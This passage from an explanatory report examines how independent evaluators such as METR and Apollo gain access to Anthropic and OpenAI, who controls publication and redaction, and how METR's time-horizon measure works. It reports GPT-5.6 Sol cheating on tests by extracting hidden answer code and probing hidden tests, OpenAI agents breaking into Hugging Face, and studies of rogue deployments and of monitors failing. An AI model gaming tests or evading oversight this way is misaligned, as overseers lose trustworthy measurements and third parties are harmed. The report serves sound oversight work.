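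The Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further, asking developers for independent control of findings, broad access to their companies and protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Signatures from people outside the evaluation business are useful because evaluators themselves would gain from these terms.

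METR published the most specific request on 14 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, according to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators would ideally see as much of the code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions normally can, including the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to examine incidents inside the companies, and gave the Hugging Face case as an example.

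METR's benchmark is more useful than the phrase "employee-like access", which developers and journalists had been using for a month. A salesperson and an engineer who trains models are both employees, but they see very different things. Under METR's wording, someone can check a promise of access by comparing what the evaluator can open with what the developer's own alignment researchers can open.

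### Trade secrets and the October 2026 talks

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand.

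Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed the account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

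Neither reply directly contradicts the story. Anthropic's is consistent with some discussions having gone as the sources described, and a company can give up the right to approve the full text while keeping tight control over particular passages. The sources were anonymous and may have favored one side in the talks. Still, the terms Anthropic published a week after the reported shift match what it told Reuters, including the approval right over newer partners.

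Developers worry most that an evaluator's staff will learn trade secrets at one company and take them to a rival. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator's value comes partly from working with several developers, the same small group of researchers moves between evaluators and developers, and companies preparing to go public have a lot to lose. But trade secrets can also be safety evidence: how a company trained a model may be commercially valuable and may also be the best clue to whether the model learned to deceive its overseers. One person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

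Besides redaction, developers have considered having an employee watch the embedded team as it works. The observer might stop someone from copying a file but would also hear what staff tell the evaluator, which would defeat the purpose of METR's private interviews. Companies could avoid most of this conflict by supervising how the team handles documents but not its conversations with staff.

The other precaution would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to individuals, an evaluation organisation could work within it, though this would be harder with a small staff. If it applied to whole organisations, each would depend on a single developer for its inside work, and nobody could compare companies from the inside.

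Every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets also gives hackers another place to steal them. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

Evaluators can partly address this concern with their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, which covers unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer METR is working with. Such rules reduce the number of people who could leak something, but researchers who change jobs will still remember what they learned.

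Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason for secrecy, that some safety information would help malicious actors. This is the best argument for redaction, because withholding such information also benefits the public. The company's remedy is to show evaluators a great deal and have them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" on everyone's behalf.

It still matters how much of that evidence reaches the public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute. In a mature field, a reader can accept an expert's verdict because other experts would probably apply the same test and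 reach the same answer, but here they might not. If a contract protects the evaluator's conclusions but lets the developer remove the reasons for them, other researchers have no reasoning to challenge.

### Who controls the text

The agreements below run from the most developer control over publication to the least.

| Control | Agreement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
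|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | METR's reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Review and approve the whole report | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Full approval | Anthropic's first tier (October 2026), used for SecureBio | Approve or block publication | What Anthropic approves |
| Redactions the evaluator can't disclose | METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI (July to August 2026) | Keep the full report private and redact the public summary | Nothing about redactions on its own authority |
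| Redactions the evaluator can disclose | METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Approve each non-public fact; leave silently before approving any | Which redactions METR thinks highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Redactions the evaluator can disclose | OpenAI's four agreements (November 2026) | Redact confidential material, with further limits for some evaluators | That it made major redactions; Apollo can also explain their effect |
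| No approval | Anthropic's second and third tiers (October 2026); METR is in the third | Require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

Even the arrangement in the bottom row allows some redaction. The rows also aren't ordered by how much an evaluator gets to see, which doesn't always match how freely it can publish. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood had unusually deep access to OpenAI but only a weak right to disclose their findings.

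#### Reports that needed approval

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Its report opened with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR's report on GPT-5 carried the same notice ten months earlier.

The notice is valuable, and an evaluator that must accept an approval clause should insist on the right to print one. But readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI changed anything. An approval right can also affect a report without anyone using it, because authors may leave out sentences they expect a communications department to cut.

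Evaluators' terms haven't improved steadily. OpenAI took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, without any right to approve its publication. The following month, it had that right over the GPT-5.6 Sol report. Evaluators and readers therefore shouldn't assume that the terms of one project apply to the next.

Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier also need its approval to publish. They carry out narrow investigations, and SecureBio is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A trial period makes sense for a partner that has never handled such material, but Anthropic decides whether the evaluator has passed, which gives a newcomer a reason to be agreeable in the reports that Anthropic can block.

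#### The summer pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

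OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though some earlier evaluations had no such restriction. They said they expected more openness in future.

There is a good case for keeping the details of such work private, because a full public account of the weak points in a company's defences would help attackers. The case for hiding that something was redacted is much weaker. A sentence saying that OpenAI had removed technical details, and that this didn't change the conclusions, would give an attacker almost no help.

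The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. A developer may well need a few weeks to fix what the evaluators found. A contract could allow for that and still set a date after which the evaluator can publish.

#### The Frontier Risk Report

Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to take part in a common exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at companies as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company was about to release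 a model.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. One week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft as a courtesy. It described this as a notice, not a request for approval, but made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

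The companies could not block the finished report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved its first non-public fact, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. A company could therefore read METR's private report on it and withdraw if it disliked the contents. Readers know which four companies stayed to the end, but cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

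METR let companies withdraw silently because it needed them to join something untried, and there might have been no report otherwise. That suits a first attempt, but in a regular exercise the published results would make the industry look better than it is, since the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to leave. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be a simple remedy.

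Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It removed some interesting supporting details without noting the omission. METR also said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

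METR's report disclosed how its terms with the companies affected what it wrote. One reader commented under the post that this might be the most important part of the report, because METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. The criticism is fair, though it relies entirely on METR's own disclosure, and few evaluators have disclosed this so plainly. METR stood by its conclusions. Readers can accept them and still treat the absence of criticism of any one company as weak evidence that there was nothing to criticize.

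#### Anthropic's upper tiers

Anthropic announced its three tiers of access for evaluators on 15 October 2026. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information than those in the first and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier has similar publication rights and adds access like an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier at the time. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was still at an early stage.

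Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

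Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR has also said that its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

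METR has some practice in judging cuts of this kind. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model in March, Anthropic gave it the unredacted original. METR could then assess how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public. Readers can't check this themselves, so an evaluator's opinion of the cuts is useful even when the evaluator can't describe what was removed.

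On paper, these are the best publication terms in the table, but Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. If METR disagrees, its remedy is to complain publicly, which has some force because it would embarrass a company that had advertised METR's independence. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners come from an authority that can demand documents and punish a bank, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

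#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

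Apollo has the most detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the company's means of controlling them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad.

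Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. It calls these rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot. They help readers see where to be less confident, even though the evidence is still missing.

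Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the claim or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from records. This would apply if an engineer said that a team had ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a careful investigator would look for corroboration anyway. But the most valuable information an employee has is often unwritten, and OpenAI would be deciding whether to confirm statements that count against it. The right to report a refusal is therefore the important part of the clause. This right will work well if Apollo can name the subject of the refused statement. Readers will learn very little if Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

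The other three agreements are narrower or looser. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of alignment after training, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

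Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but both points are reasons to hesitate before counting it as an independent check.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise on access

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to bring in embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators employee-like access. Critics of the November agreements say OpenAI hasn't done so.

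In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the four evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, it has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a concern would therefore have to tell the company first, and some will keep quiet.

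None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, which Von Arx considers a glaring omission. The messages would show what employees worried about at the time, before anyone prepared an answer for an outsider. They also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably refuse to share them all. It could still share the channels where its safety teams discuss the models being evaluated.

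Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's primary job. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, says a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company have the final say over much of what the investigators examine or set different terms for each of them.

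Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week there he watched outside evaluators haggle for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's public commitment. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI over their dismissal, which may bias their account, but the published terms support their description of the access.

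OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said it drew up its procedures with input from the evaluators.

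Even if all of this is true, Apollo's access still falls short of that of an OpenAI employee, who doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. Anthropic also withholds important things from METR, including model architecture, but it lets its staff talk to METR much as they would to one another. The two evaluators' publication rights differ less, since Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions comes fairly close to what Anthropic has given METR. OpenAI can also reasonably say that it has met the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation without specifying how much an evaluator should see, but Altman's pledge was more demanding.

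Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as useful work by credible groups that OpenAI had let in voluntarily, and he hoped the pilot would lead to something better. Two further assessments under discussion will show whether it does. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access and information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring but haven't yet settled its scope.

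## Making methods open enough to check

The right to publish is of little use to readers if the report doesn't explain how the evaluator got its result. Scores for AI models depend heavily on test conditions, so two careful teams can get very different numbers from what looks like the same model. Outsiders can sort out such a disagreement only if both teams have published their conditions.

### What a reader needs to know

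| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer may test a pre-release version that differs from the one it sells |
| Tools and prompts around the model | The same model can do much better with different software around it |
| Number of attempts | Solving a problem once in ten tries is easier than solving it on the only try |
| Computing budget | Models usually do better with more room to reason |
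| Scoring rules | Someone has to decide whether partial answers and cheating count |
| Human baselines | A comparison with people depends on who they were, how many took part and what they had to gain |
| Uncertainty | A gap between two models may be chance |
| Gaps in the testing | A reassuring result covers only what the evaluator tried |

An evaluator can disclose all of this without printing a single test question.

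Epoch AI's April 2025 result for OpenAI's o3 model shows why these details matter. Epoch measured a score of about 10% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI had announced more than 25%, but the two had used different versions of o3 and different sets of problems. Epoch added that OpenAI might also have used more computing or a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and manages its steps. Both scores could therefore be correct, but nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributed to the gap. Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score as 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

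ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning in AI, made a cleaner comparison in 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 test asks a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The second scaffold also cost less to run, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the second scaffold, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

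Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. Sol would probably have scored higher under comparable conditions, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score substantially.

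Where it can, an evaluator should publish both a model's score with a standard scaffold and its score with the best setup the evaluator found. The standard score makes it easier to compare developers, but the higher score matters more for safety, because someone misusing a model will look for the setup that works best.

### What can stay private

Developers may train on test questions and answers that are on the internet, even by accident, and a model can then repeat answers it has memorised. Evaluators therefore publish a sample and hold back the rest. METR did this with its software tasks, and the sample was enough for Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, to judge their quality. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argued that METR's central measure rested on a flawed premise, but he found the sample problems diverse and often challenging. One problem, about matching payments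 across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification and took experts nearly 24 hours on average.

A held-back set also lets readers check for memorisation, since a model that has memorised the public answers should do worse on the private questions. The secrecy is imperfect because an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial model, which is why ARC Prize calls its hidden set "semi-private". For models that anyone can download, METR looks for a hosting company that won't retain the data.

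Evaluators can't as easily publish sample questions when the subject is hazardous. If they test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they can report how many questions they used, who wrote them and how well human experts did, but publishing even one good example might help someone who intends harm. A trusted reviewer, such as another evaluator or a government institute, can partly make up for this by reading the full material and saying publicly whether it supports the conclusion. This works only if the reviewer has no stake in the result and is free to publish disagreements.

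In autumn 2026, METR in effect served as the trusted reviewer at Anthropic, where the secrets were commercial. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

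According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This concern has some merit even on safety grounds alone, because revealing how to accelerate AI research could speed up the whole industry. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

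METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is a good reason to bring in a second reviewer, because another team with the same access could reasonably arrive at a different number, and the public would learn something from the difference.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has published the analysis code and raw results, so outsiders can redo the calculation, but it has not published most of the tasks.

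METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.

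To test a model, METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and tokens. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

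p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 per doubling of task length. The formula uses natural logarithms, so this slope corresponds to a β of about 1.44. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 23 minutes.

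Someone could therefore say this model has a one-hour or a 23-minute horizon, depending on the success rate they chose. The gap can be wider for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. By the same formula, its slope was only about 0.4 per doubling.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length.

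METR estimates the uncertainty by drawing many random samples from its tasks and results and refitting the curve to each one. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. It therefore accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for every way the method might be wrong.

### What critics found, and METR's replies

Critics made good use of what METR had published. METR answered the main criticisms in notes in January and March 2026, and enlarged the test between the two notes.

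#### Realism

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, seldom punish a single mistake, rarely require careful use of limited resources, and take place in environments that change only when the model changes them. METR had also scored each longer task for "messiness". Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

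The criticism is sound about the level of ability but less damaging to the trend, because models could be bad at messy work and still be improving at it quickly. In its January note, METR (2026) accepted that benchmark tasks differ from real ones in many ways and that horizons vary enormously between subjects. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. The note's writer, one of the method's main authors, stood by the growth rate over several years and a rough forecast based on it, but didn't defend the exact horizon of any one model.

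#### Human baselines

Witkin also examined the people whose completion times were used to set the task lengths. Most of the tasks came from HCAST, a collection for which METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original time horizon study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of those tasks, or about three per task. Witkin objects that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general, and that hourly pay rewarded them for being slow. METR also paid bonuses for success and for beating everyone else's time, which weakens the objection about pay.

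Slow baseliners would make every model look better, because the same task would count as longer. METR agreed that top engineers would be faster, but said it had left out failed attempts, and including them would have raised the estimated lengths. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. An error that grew with task length would be a bigger problem for the trend. Tom Cunningham, a METR staff member, had raised this possibility because METR had no human times for most of the longer tasks, and so might have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

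#### Too few long tasks

In *How to game the METR plot*, the researcher Shashwat Goel argued that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, so getting one or two more of them right would noticeably raise a model's time horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which developers already train their models to solve. The Decoder misreported this criticism, saying that the whole test had 14 samples when it had 170 tasks.

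On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 while being timed, and the lengths of the others were estimates.

The update gave the critics some of their best evidence. METR had changed the tasks and the testing software but not the basic method, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and chance. Most of the new horizons were within the old error bars, but those were very wide.

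*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are so wide that the test can't separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours in early April 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

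#### The curve itself

In March, METR (2026) disclosed a mistake of its own. Its software had included an unnecessary penalty that made the curves too shallow, and fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices and published the results for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the limit of the test:

- Other curve shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
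- Using only private tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might cut it by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of this.

METR found an odd weakness in its time-horizon estimates when it rescored Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. The flatter curve predicted more success on long tasks, where there were few results to constrain it.

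Witkin found that 11 of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify had public solutions, and suspected that these had inflated scores. When METR removed the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell further, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it was far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 was good at this kind of task and that a few tasks had a large effect.

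As METR concluded, reasonable changes to its method mostly kept the estimates within its published intervals, but most of the changes lowered the newest models' time horizons, and their effects can add up. With only private tasks and the correction for task lengths, METR's standard curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR warned against relying on any of these adjusted numbers and still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Few readers could have found these weaknesses without METR's help, and METR lost little by publishing them, since its main claim was about how horizons grew over several years.

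### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

By then the test was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged version nearly saturated, and in May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, and it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs.

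| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR endorsed none of these figures. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes gave an estimate about nine times as long as the longest task in the test. The low figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Sol's cheating was also evidence of a real and worrying skill, though not the one the test was meant to measure. METR added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might see a different rate.

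If an evaluator had published only the result of its standard scoring rule, readers would have seen 11.3 hours, a figure that Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly on a par with Opus 4.6. They would have had no reason to suspect that a different scoring rule could raise it more than twentyfold.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Neither is very strong support, because the scores came from the model's developer and a trend can't rule out a model that breaks it. But METR stated its grounds, so readers can decide how much to discount the conclusion.

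METR was similarly open about OpenAI's legal right to approve the report. It wrote that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to OpenAI's review, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

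### The method in late 2026

METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The test now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

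These tasks partly address the complaint about realism. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change but said the field needed much more work of this kind. The tasks also make results harder to check, because readers have to trust METR's staff to recognise a useful evaluation, whereas a program can verify that code runs. METR could publish some of the rejected designs with its researchers' scores, so that outsiders could see whether they agree with them.

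The technology writer Ramez Naam renewed the criticism the same day in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. He argues that forecasts built on METR's graph greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the overstatement is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below the roughly 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

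Some of the gap is to be expected because METR times people who are new to a task. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and would finish the same job sooner, so it would count as a shorter task. OpenAI's work is also messier than METR's tests. Naam's criticism therefore applies mainly to people who read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work, which METR had repeatedly warned against. OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses, because they rest on the company's own estimates of success and task length for internal work that outsiders can't inspect.

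## Reaching a first audience without overstating findings

METR repeatedly warned against reading a time horizon as hours of an employee's work, but many people read it that way anyway. How readers interpret a careful result depends on what they need it for and whether they see the whole report or only its chart.

### Who might rely on a finding

A developer's own safety staff can act fastest, because they can fix a fault before release. They need enough detail to reproduce it, including the model version, the settings and the transcript. Cotra, who often talks to researchers at AI companies, says they study rival companies' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical help but seldom find enough detail. An evaluator can report privately to these staff without publishing, but then nobody else can judge the quality of its work.

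Outside researchers want data they can reanalyse. METR posted the full datasets from two experiments on programmers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-examined the second and estimated that AI sped up work by 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Publishing data works well for a little-known group because researchers can check the numbers without knowing anything about who collected them.

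Governments need facts that hold up when a company disputes them, and they need to know who controlled the evaluator's access. After METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two scholars at the Institute for Law & AI used METR's report to argue for a federal body that could compel evidence. Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The scholars trusted the report enough to rely on it, but they also treated it as proof that invited investigators aren't enough.

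Buyers choose between named products, so they want current versions compared under conditions like their own. An insurer would also want to know how often a failure happens in ordinary use and how much it costs. Evaluators seldom measure either. A model that misbehaves in 4% of scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior could misbehave far less often at an insurer's client, or more often if the client's staff routinely give it badly written tasks.

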